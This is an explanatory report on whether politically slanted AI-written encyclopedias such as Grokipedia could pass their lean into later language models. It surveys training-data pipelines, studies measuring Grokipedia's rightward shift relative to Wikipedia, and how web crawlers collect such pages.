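# Politically slanted AI-written encyclopedias as training data for later language models

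## How web text becomes a language model, and why encyclopedias matter

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. These collections have included encyclopedia articles since at least 2020. Language models now also write encyclopedia articles in bulk, and their owners publish them on the open web, where other developers can collect them to train new models. The best-known case is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. If such an encyclopedia is politically slanted, models trained on it might pick up the slant and pass it on to later models through the text they write.

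How likely that is depends on how developers turn web pages into a model, and the largest companies disclose little about this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose what to reveal about their training data, so the detailed figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest account of the pipeline, describing the institute's data stage by stage, though commercial models may well differ.

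### From web page to model

Before an encyclopedia article can affect a language model, a web crawl, which is an automated collection of web pages, has to pick it up. The largest public crawl is Common Crawl, and the Olmo 3 team started with 104 of its snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents. Software then strips out menus, adverts and HTML code and keeps the running text. Simple rules discard spam, adult sites, extremely long or short pages and anything not in English, which left Olmo 3 with 38.8 billion documents. Exact copies made up 67% of those, and removing them along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. A quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages so that developers can keep the high-scoring ones, then ranked these documents. The last step was mixing, in which developers decide how much of each source and topic to include and how often to repeat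 it. The web portion of the final Olmo 3 mix held 3.15 billion documents, with the best-scoring pages repeated up to seven times.

The article about the town has a better chance of reaching the final mix than the one in eighty suggested by the drop from 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion, because the starting count includes the same pages collected repeatedly in successive crawls. Removing exact copies alone cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset made from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Of the 9.7 billion distinct English documents in the Olmo 3 pool, up to a third made the final mix. The process is fairly standard. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same sequence of extraction, cleaning, duplicate removal and model-based filtering for crawls up to October 2025.

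The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions more accurate. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens. Many developers now finish with a shorter phase, called midtraining or annealing, that uses selected material.

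Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant and shapes how it answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a typical version. The model first imitates example conversations, then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and on ratings meant to reflect human preferences. A finished assistant may also look up web pages while it answers. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights, so a chatbot that cites Grokipedia after a web search may not have been trained on it.

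### Why encyclopedias count for more than their size

A reference corpus is a large collection of encyclopedia-style articles presented as neutral fact. Wikipedia is the most important one for training, and it is tiny by the standards of a modern dataset. The English edition has about 3 to 10 billion tokens, depending on the snapshot and the counting method. Developers have given it special treatment for years despite its small size.

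The clearest early case is GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI sampled the sources it judged better more often than their size warranted. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the filtered Common Crawl text only 0.44 times, so a sentence in Wikipedia was used nearly eight times as often as one from an ordinary web page. Other developers of that period did much the same. *Dated Data* (2024), a study of models' knowledge cutoff dates, reports that the Pile, a widely used open dataset, contained Wikipedia three times over. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, left wikipedia.org out of its crawl text because its developers expected users to add high-quality sources separately.

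Wikipedia also served as a model of good text. Google's *GLaM* (2021) trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites from the rest of the web, and used it to choose web pages. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) discarded pages that did not resemble those that Wikipedia articles cite as references. To rebuild LLaMA's dataset, *RedPajama* (2024) extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a classifier on them. It also sorted web pages by how predictable each one was to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia itself made up a few percent of the mix in those years, but its style and choice of sources also helped determine which other pages were included.

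*Polyglot or Not?* (2023) offers some evidence that Wikipedia's extra weight in the training data affected the models. LLaMA recalled facts better in languages where the average Wikipedia page mentioned more distinct subjects from the paper's fact test, with a correlation of 0.78. This is only suggestive, because languages with rich Wikipedias also tend to have rich web text in general, and a correlation across languages cannot separate the effects of the two.

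Wikipedia's role has been more mixed since 2025. Its share of pretraining has dropped sharply as datasets have grown. In *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the pretraining tokens, with no repetition. *SwaFlow* (2026), a separate project, recounted the same dataset with a different tokenizer and found the same share. *Olmo 3* argues that a small source, however good, may make little difference at pretraining scale and belongs in the later phase, midtraining. That phase includes 3 billion tokens of machine-generated questions and answers derived from Wikipedia, which make up 3% of midtraining and are more text than the original articles contributed to pretraining.

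NVIDIA has taken a similar approach. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a switch to mainly high-quality datasets for the last 6% of pretraining and cites Wikipedia as an example. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites Wikipedia as an example of the high-quality data used late in pretraining. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Wikipedia is still a separate data category, and the switch to the quality-weighted mix comes earlier, after about 75% of pretraining.

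*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full training recipe for a model named Soofi S. The model was scheduled to train on English Wikipedia five times in the main phase and twice more in the next, but not at all on more than four trillion tokens of web text in the "medium quality" tier.

| Source | Year | Wikipedia's share of pretraining | Passes over Wikipedia |
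|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (GPT-3) | 2020 | 3% | 3.4 |
| *GLaM* | 2021 | 6% | – |
| *LLaMA* | 2023 | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| *Olmo 3* | 2025 | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | under 1 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, as given by Droste and colleagues | 2025 | 0.6%, then 1.3% | – |
| Droste and colleagues (Soofi S) | 2026 | 0.22%, then 0.32% | 5, then 2 |

A small percentage of the training data can still be a large amount of text. NVIDIA's 0.6% of a 23.5-trillion-token training phase is roughly 140 billion tokens, many times as many as English Wikipedia contains, so the category must include heavy repetition or material beyond the English articles.

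Wikipedia is also less certain to be the standard for judging other pages. The Olmo 3 quality classifier was trained with chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as its examples of good text.

Developers typically add Wikipedia by name, as a separate download. An AI-written encyclopedia does not necessarily get this treatment. Its pages are collected like any other web pages and kept only if they score well enough in filtering. They might still benefit from resembling text that developers value.

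### What slant is

Slant means a consistent lean in one political direction, through choice of facts, sources, emphasis or wording, measured against a stated comparison text. It does not require a single false statement. Suppose the town in the example is Eldham, an invented place, and two encyclopedias cover the same decision by its council:

- Eldham raised its minimum wage in 2019, and over the next three years the share of households in poverty fell from 14% to 11%.
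- Eldham raised its minimum wage in 2019, and over the next three years forty-one restaurants closed.

Both sentences can be true, and neither states that the wage caused what followed, but they will leave readers with different views of minimum wages. An encyclopedia has a slant when it makes the same kind of choice in thousands of articles, not just one. A single word can also change a reader's view. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) points out that Grokipedia has an article titled "Great Replacement theory", where Wikipedia's title has "conspiracy theory".

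The definition of slant includes a comparison text because nobody has a neutral encyclopedia to measure from. Researchers usually compare against Wikipedia. For instance, Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026) matched 1,387 city articles across Grokipedia and Wikipedia in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*. Wikipedia has biases too, as even Gildersleve (2025), a harsh critic of Grokipedia, acknowledges in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans left can accept every measurement of Grokipedia's distance from it and call the difference a correction. Although the measurements can't settle that dispute, they can show whether a text differs from Wikipedia in a consistent direction and whether a model trained on that text moves the same way.

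Factual error and loss of variety are separate problems from political slant. The Prospect essay reports that Grokipedia made up a subtitle for the first book by the essay's author, an error that favors no political side. When developers repeatedly train models on model output, the text the models produce can become duller and less accurate, a process known as model collapse, but it need not become politically slanted.

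Someone who deliberately plants text wants it to end up in a training set, but a slanted encyclopedia may be written only for human readers and end up there by accident. Text that the developer did not mean to include is called contamination.

These differences affect what a filter can catch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that some of the models whose answers NVIDIA's engineers were copying produced responses that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The engineers removed these responses by searching for wording such as "our party" or "our values". That method works on openly partisan text, but both Eldham sentences would get past it and past a fact-checker.

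### Slanted encyclopedias before AI

Encyclopedias with a political purpose supplied material to their successors before language models were involved. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, first published in 1926, had the declared aim of proving that socialist culture was better than capitalist culture, as Prospect recounts. It later became the Great Russian Encyclopedia, which supplied material for Ruwiki, a pro-Russian offshoot of Wikipedia. In the United States, Conservapedia was created as a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. Gildersleve places it and Ruwiki in a long line of challengers to Wikipedia, whose success has mostly been limited or local.

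Producing a slanted encyclopedia used to take a state or a committed group of volunteers, but a language model can now do it with computing time. NVIDIA had a language model revise English Wikipedia's articles for clarity and formatting, dropping the reference sections in the process. This was one small step among many in preparing its data. Rewritten articles like these count as synthetic text, as do articles a model writes from scratch.

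AI-written articles are cheap to produce, so an AI encyclopedia can grow large quickly. About three weeks after Grokipedia launched, Gildersleve put it at 885,000 articles. English Wikipedia, which volunteers had been building since 2001, had 7.1 million. Grokipedia's count somewhat overstates how much it produced itself, since much of its content came straight from Wikipedia.

For training, the most important difference between Grokipedia and earlier encyclopedias is probably that it has a single author, the chatbot Grok. Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, published in eighteenth-century France, had around 150 named contributors, some radical and some orthodox. Wikipedia's editors argue in public, and an overly partisan passage tends to attract an opponent. On Grokipedia, readers can suggest edits, but only Grok can check them and change an article. The political leans of many human authors partly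 cancel out, whereas any lean a single model has can recur in every article it writes, and a later model could learn that pattern. The upside is that an owner who wanted to remove a lean could rewrite the whole encyclopedia at once.

### Four conditions

Slanted encyclopedias are a problem as training data only if four things are all true, and each needs its own evidence. Even a careful demonstration that Grokipedia leans to the right, for example, would not show whether any model has changed because of it.

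1. The text is slanted. The lean has to run consistently through many articles, and a handful of embarrassing entries would not be enough.
2. Developers collect it and keep it. A page that no crawler fetches, or that a filter throws out, has no effect on a model's weights.
3. It moves the model. The slanted pages have to shift the model's answers measurably in spite of the trillions of other tokens in the mix, and the shift has to survive post-training.
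4. The movement persists or grows in later models. Each generation, meaning each round in which developers train a model on data that includes the output of earlier models, could dilute the lean, pass it on unchanged or enlarge it. Growth of this kind is bias amplification, and it is what would turn a flaw in one model into a lasting problem.

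## How an AI-written encyclopedia comes to lean, and how the lean is measured

Grokipedia can pass a political lean on to later models only if its articles have one. A lean could come from Grok's training, xAI's instructions, the web pages Grok draws on, the choice of articles to rewrite, or the edits Grok later accepts. xAI has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. Several research groups have instead compared the finished articles with Wikipedia's.

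### Grokipedia's first year

xAI opened the site on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 entries. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of them over the next three days and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. (Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this work independently.) They cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and had a small model turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two chunks that cover the same ground in similar words score close to 1.

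On this measure, the 56% of Grokipedia articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Both groups include word-for-word copies. The entry on the Mejia power station in India does not credit Wikipedia but repeats its typo, "Commissioned on 1996".

Grokipedia listed over 6 million articles by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) found that the average length of 1,394 articles on politicians fell from about 15,500 words in the launch version to 6,500 in version 0.2, which they collected in late March.

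A mass rewrite on March 14 may explain part of that drop. xAI did not announce one, but DiResta and Robertson inferred it from the public edit log. Readers attach each suggested edit to a highlighted passage, and after that date the software relabeled many accepted suggestions as rejected because it could no longer find the passages. Some of those edits were still in the articles, so the log doesn't reliably show which suggestions Grok accepted.

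Then the editing stopped. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found practically no decisions after April 24. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and the body text hadn't changed in any of them.

Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from September 30, also describes Grok rechecking entries and processing readers' suggestions again. In November, Koch and Posztos (2026) still described the review of user edits as halted in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, but they relied on DiResta and Robertson's August article. The restart is therefore probably real, but the evidence is a few news reports, and it is unclear how fully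 editing has resumed.

### Where a lean can get in

The most obvious possible cause of a slant is the model's own political leaning. Vlahos and colleagues review earlier tests of chatbots' political views, most of which place the leading models left of center. The results for Grok conflict. One evaluation found that it leans left like most of the others, while another found that it was the only one of eight models to lean right. If Grok does lean left, that can't explain why its encyclopedia is to the right of Wikipedia, and the cause would have to be its instructions or its sources.

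Instructions alone can measurably shift the slant of the text. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory, with no web access. For three topics, they ran each model under three personas: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. The persona applied at every stage, including outlining, writing and choosing which linked subjects got their own articles. Each of the 27 combinations of model, topic and persona produced about 1,000 articles.

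The researchers then counted words from 24 politically relevant categories in a sample of 30 subjects per combination. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles contained 5.6 more words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" per 1,000 content words than the conservative ones. The conservative articles used more words related to development. On the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning articles mentioned more grassroots organizers, while the conservative ones focused on established institutions.

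Factual accuracy hardly changed with the persona. Of the claims that the checking model could confirm or refute, the share it confirmed differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas writing on the same topic with the same model. A fact-checker would see little difference between their articles, as with the two Eldham sentences.

The personas also had little effect on uncontested subjects. Of 648 statistical comparisons across the main topics, 37 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, and the political differences disappeared for ancient Babylon. Two other uncontested subjects, quantum physics and the manga *One Piece*, produced only 6 significant shifts. The samples were small and the correction was strict, so the experiment may well have missed subtler effects. Word counts also can't detect facts an article leaves out.

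LLMpedia shows what an openly political instruction does, but nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok received one. According to Adair, Musk said programmers told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, modify and delete content. The instructions Musk described contain no political direction, but they leave Grok a lot of discretion.

Grok used that discretion unevenly. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) modeled which Wikipedia pages were included in the launch version and which of those Grok rewrote. Inclusion depended largely on popularity. With other factors held constant, the chance of inclusion rose from 0.5% for a page with few views to 83% for a page in the most-viewed group. Among included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those whose Wikipedia editors had recently been undoing each other's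 changes.

Hadad and colleagues counted every page without the Wikipedia credit as rewritten, but the Mejia entry shows that this is not always right. Still, the credit is missing far more often from articles on controversial topics. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93% of the 2,056 articles on Wikipedia's list of such topics lacked it, compared with 44% of all Grokipedia entries. Articles on biology, computing and sports were mostly credited copies, while most of those on politics, history, religion and people's lives were not. Choosing these articles to rewrite doesn't favor either political side, but any lean in Grok's writing will show up most in political articles.

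Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's. The 100 sites Grokipedia cites most include 19 academic sites and 29 mainstream news outlets, while Wikipedia's top 100 include 2 academic sites and 40 mainstream news outlets. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sites Wikipedia's editors class as "generally unreliable" supply 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. According to figures from Mantzarlis that DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cite at least one site that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

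Grading Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list is a little circular, particularly since Grokipedia's founder objects to the list. But a set of domain ratings that combines several expert sources gave a similar result, with 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations going to sites in the upper part of the scale, against 27.4% of Wikipedia's. Both encyclopedias rarely cite the worst sites, which account for about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, including 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Neither the list nor the ratings cover most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

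Weak sources can lean in different directions. Grokipedia cites Breitbart and the Hindu-nationalist magazine Swarajya, but also Chinese and Iranian state media, all of which Wikipedia almost never cites. How Grok handles these sources matters more for slant. Its article "Clinton body count" cites the conspiracy site InfoWars for claims about suspicious deaths without any warning about the source. In *Grokipedia*, an early review, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several errors to bad sources that the model had used uncritically.

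About 1,050 citations link to public conversations with Grok itself. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. That leading question produced text that Grok later used as a source, without any new training.

Accepted edits are the hardest of the five routes to assess. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) quotes an experienced Wikipedia editor, under the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had submitted over 100 suggestions to Grokipedia. Belmont described the process as proposing a change, citing sources and trying to persuade the AI. In the early months the median decision time was about three minutes, and before the April halt Grok approved 76.5% of factual edits. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by then the chatbot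 was both proposing and approving most changes. In DiResta and Robertson's larger sample, automated accounts made 57.8% of all edit requests, and 13 people made 42.6% of the human requests.

A few determined users could therefore have had a real effect, and the log contains attempts to bias articles politically. DiResta and Robertson did not sort suggestions by political direction, so it is unknown whether accepted edits pushed the encyclopedia left or right.

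### What the comparisons found

Embedding similarity measures how much two texts differ, but not whether one is further left or right. Controversial articles averaged 0.73 and the others 0.82, so Grok changed the controversial ones more, but the scores would look the same if it had moved them all to the left. Triedman and Mantzarlis quote examples that do suggest a direction, though they say these are too few to establish a pattern. Wikipedia's article on masculism, for instance, cites scholars who regard the movement as misogynist, while Grokipedia's defends the movement's claims as resting on "verifiable statistics".

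Other groups have tried to measure the direction of the lean. The widest comparison after the launch scrape is a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by researchers at two Dublin universities. According to Trinity College Dublin's summary, the researchers found that many articles closely resemble Wikipedia's, but a substantial subset differs markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

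| Study | Articles compared | Date of Grokipedia text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | 883,858, nearly the whole site | October 2025 | Embedding similarity and source ratings |
| Trinity College Dublin | Nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages | – | Style, sourcing and political leaning |
| Hadad and colleagues | Introductions of 374 pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories | October–November 2025 | Share of sentences that a language model labeled as praise or as conflict |
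| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 government members from around the world | March 2026 | Neutrality ratings from four language models |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,162 US politicians, later 1,614 | February and November 2026 | A classifier's estimate of which side the author supports |

Hadad and colleagues found the smallest differences. Pages with a lot of praise on Wikipedia tended to have a lot on Grokipedia too, with correlations of 0.47 for US politics and 0.65 for geopolitics. The exceptions were mostly in US politics. Grokipedia's introductions for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth had more praise and less about controversy than Wikipedia's. The researchers also mapped who supports or opposes whom in the articles, and more than three-quarters of the people and groups had nearly the same position on both sites.

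Vlahos and colleagues covered many more countries. They assigned members of government who had served between 2016 and 2023 their parties' expert-coded positions on nine scales, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased in either direction.

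A party's economic position best predicted how favorably Grokipedia treated its politicians. When a politician's party was one standard deviation further right on economics, with the other scales held constant, the Grokipedia article scored 0.22 points higher. This effect was consistent but modest, at about a fifth of one step on the rating scale. For each standard deviation increase in a party's support for LGBT equality, its politicians scored 0.095 points lower on Grokipedia and 0.077 points higher on Wikipedia.

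Koch and Posztos ran each sentence of a biography through a classifier that estimates the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In one of their examples, Wikipedia reports plainly that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

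In February, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. The average shift for the 590 Democratic biographies was 0.001, and 53% were further right. When the researchers collected the same people's articles again in November, after the March rewrite, the averages were 0.125 and 0.000, so whatever produces the lean evidently survived the rewrite.

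The Democratic average hides movement in both directions. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared the shift with DW-NOMINATE, a score based on roll-call votes that runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. The best-fitting line was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score.

By that line, a conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The direction changes near −0.3, so many moderate Democrats move right and the most liberal ones move left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favor a party. The stretching is clear, but the equation also moves a politician with a score of zero right by 0.067, and they underplay this in their summary.

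They suggest that Grok may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. This fits Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grokipedia generally describes politicians more favorably than Wikipedia does. It does not explain why Grokipedia describes the economic right most favorably, so there is probably another cause too.

Direct favoritism toward Musk's allies doesn't appear to explain the lean. In races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000, Republicans' biographies shifted only 0.016 more than those of Republicans in comparable races, a difference within the margin of error. But the two groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

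These results concern only politicians, who are a tiny part of the encyclopedia. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, from athletes to composers, the average shift was 0.002. The millions of articles that xAI added after launch have had much less scrutiny than articles about famous people.

### How far to trust AI judges

Most of these results depend on one AI system grading another's writing. The four judges in the Vlahos audit differed widely in strictness. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. All four gave the same rating to 24% of articles, although their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Grok's gap was the smallest, at 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for Claude. The researchers have not yet checked the ratings against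 those of human readers.

The judges may also lean politically. A judge that treats mildly left-wing writing as neutral will mark a mildly right-wing article as biased and a mildly left-wing one as fair, even if the two are equally far from the center. This is a serious problem for the claim that Grokipedia is *less neutral* than Wikipedia. It matters much less for the claim that Grokipedia treats right-wing politicians *more favorably than Wikipedia does*, because the same judge rated both articles and a constant error cancels out in the comparison.

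Vlahos and colleagues took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which could also have biased the result. When they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This check addresses the wording of the prompt, but it can't rule out that the judges learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality during pretraining, where developers have often given Wikipedia extra weight.

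Koch and Posztos acknowledge a different weakness in their classifier. It can't reliably distinguish an author who takes a conservative position from one who accurately describes a conservative politician's positions. An article that describes a senator's votes in more detail could score as more partisan without being unfair. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the pattern holds in the third of pairs where the two articles are closest in length. A count of phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, which uses no language model, was also higher in Grokipedia's Republican biographies. But a phrase count has the same weakness, and people would need to read and label individual sentences to settle the question.

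Despite these problems, the evidence is fairly solid that Grokipedia's coverage of politicians is on average to the right of Wikipedia's. Methods with different flaws, applied to different samples, produced this result, though none of them can determine where the political center is.

### Whether Wikipedia leans left

xAI's defense is that Wikipedia was off-center to begin with. Musk has called it "Wokepedia" and an extension of legacy media propaganda, and promised that Grokipedia would correct the lean. Musk's aim was an encyclopedia he regards as more neutral, as McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, puts it.

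Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia leans left. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tends, mildly to moderately, to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment. They also cite 2012 work by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, which found that many articles on US politics were biased and that the direction of the bias changed over time. The audit by Vlahos and colleagues found Wikipedia somewhat more favorable to politicians from parties with liberal positions on LGBT rights and immigration, but found no significant lean on economics. If the AI judges in the audit lean left, they may have underestimated Wikipedia's lean.

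Critics also have a plausible explanation for how Wikipedia could come to lean. Its editors are disproportionately young, white, Western and male, and they decide which sources count as reliable. Wikipedia relies heavily on mainstream news outlets, so an editor who thinks those outlets lean left will expect Wikipedia to lean left too.

A difference in sentiment toward politicians is limited evidence of slant, because some politicians behave better than others and an accurate encyclopedia would reflect that in its tone. This also applies to Grokipedia's warmer treatment of the right.

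Wikimedia's public reply has mostly been about process. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, told PolitiFact that Wikipedia's work is open to public review and carefully documents its sources. This answers the charge of secrecy well, but an open process can still produce a lean if the people taking part share one. A 2018 study by Greenstein and Zhu, cited by Koch and Posztos, found less bias in Wikipedia articles that had gone through more revisions, which is some evidence that openness helps.

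One small study directly supports xAI's case. Eibl and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to place six pairs of articles on a left–right scale. According to Vlahos and colleagues, the classifier rated both encyclopedias as mostly left-leaning, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. On that scale, Grokipedia would be closer to the center. Six pairs are far too few to generalize from, and the result depends on where the classifier's designers put the midpoint, but it illustrates how an encyclopedia could be to the right of Wikipedia without being right-wing.

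Individual articles may well have improved. Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about his career, but he thinks the site can add balance where Wikipedia lacks it. He notes that Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work.

Even people who disagree about where the political center lies can partly test whether Grokipedia as a whole works as a correction. A correction for a general left-wing lean should move articles to the right by a similar amount whatever the politician's views. The constant of 0.067 in Koch and Posztos's equation looks like such a shift, but the rest of the equation does not, because Grokipedia's lean rises with a politician's conservatism about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues found something similar using a quite different method. In their study, the ideology of a politician's party explains 22% of the variation in how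 favorably Grokipedia treats them, compared with only 6% on Wikipedia. Part of this difference could arise because Grokipedia describes politicians' beliefs more fully. But even someone who is sure that Wikipedia leans left should expect a corrected encyclopedia to depend less than Wikipedia on its subjects' politics, not more, as Grokipedia does.

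## How slanted pages enter web crawls

Grokipedia's slant can reach another company's model only if someone collects its pages. Developers outside the largest companies usually get their web pages from Common Crawl, which publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl says its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The largest developers also run their own crawlers.

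### What decides whether a crawler collects a page

Most sites have a text file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may fetch. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two lines in that file are enough to keep its crawler, CCBot, out of a whole site. CCBot obeys the file, but other crawlers can ignore it.

CCBot also has to find the page. It follows links from other sites, except those marked "nofollow", and reads site maps, which are lists of a site's pages that the owner can announce in robots.txt. A site map is especially useful for a large new site because it includes pages that nobody has linked to yet.

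CCBot finds more pages than it can fetch, so it gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links. It also uses PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. Common Crawl archives only a random subset of each site's pages, even for high-scoring sites. Outsiders can't easily tell how big that subset is. Common Crawl says an index that would show it is still in public testing.

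The last requirement is that the page itself contains the text. Many modern sites send the browser an almost empty page and a script that then loads the article. CCBot saves the page but does not run the script, so its copy lacks the article.

Grokipedia meets most of these conditions. When Hadad and colleagues collected the launch version, its site map listed 876,250 pages, and a simple program that runs no scripts could download nearly all of them. About 5% contained only a notice that the page did not exist yet. The others evidently had their text in the HTML itself, where CCBot could read it. By August 2026, the site map had grown to 5.9 million pages, according to DiResta and Robertson.

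Grokipedia also has a fair number of incoming links. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias using data from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company with its own web crawler, and counted 8,016 sites that link to Grokipedia. Wikipedia has about 2 million linking sites, but most websites have far fewer than Grokipedia. About four months after Grokipedia's launch, the Ahrefs crawler had found 737,930 of its pages. That is fewer than the site launched with, so the crawler had missed some, but it shows that an outside company could collect Grokipedia in bulk.

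It is unclear whether Grokipedia's robots.txt file allows CCBot to crawl the site, but the owner has set legal conditions on using its text. The owner, xAI, now calls itself SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (SpaceXSI, 2026) place Grokipedia's text under the company's Community License, and some of it also under the Creative Commons license that Wikipedia uses. The November 2025 version of the Community License (xAI, 2025) prohibited using the licensed material to train general-purpose AI models, except for modified versions of xAI's own models.

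CCBot does not check licenses, so Grokipedia's license keeps its pages out of a training set only if a developer looks up the terms and removes them. That is a lot to expect of someone processing billions of pages from millions of sites. The license also does not prevent SpaceXSI from training Grok on its own encyclopedia.

### How much of the crawl is AI text

Grokipedia is a small part of a larger growth in the AI-generated content that crawlers collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of this growth, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

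The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, because a simple random sample would have included very few pages from the web's most important sites. They sampled up to 20,000 sites from each snapshot, taking all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and a random selection from the other tiers. They then drew random pages from each sampled site and kept only those with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. To estimate figures for the whole crawl, they weighted each kind of page by its share of the crawl.

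Two programs then looked for AI text. Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which the researchers used only on pages with some English, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that contains AI text. If a share *p* of pages really contains AI text, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

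flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Open Pangram catches roughly 72.5% of AI-written English text and wrongly flags roughly 4.5% of human-written English text. If a detector with those rates flags 25% of English pages, correcting for both kinds of error gives a true share of AI-written pages of about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which the false-alarm rate depends on a page's language, length, type of web address and PageRank tier.

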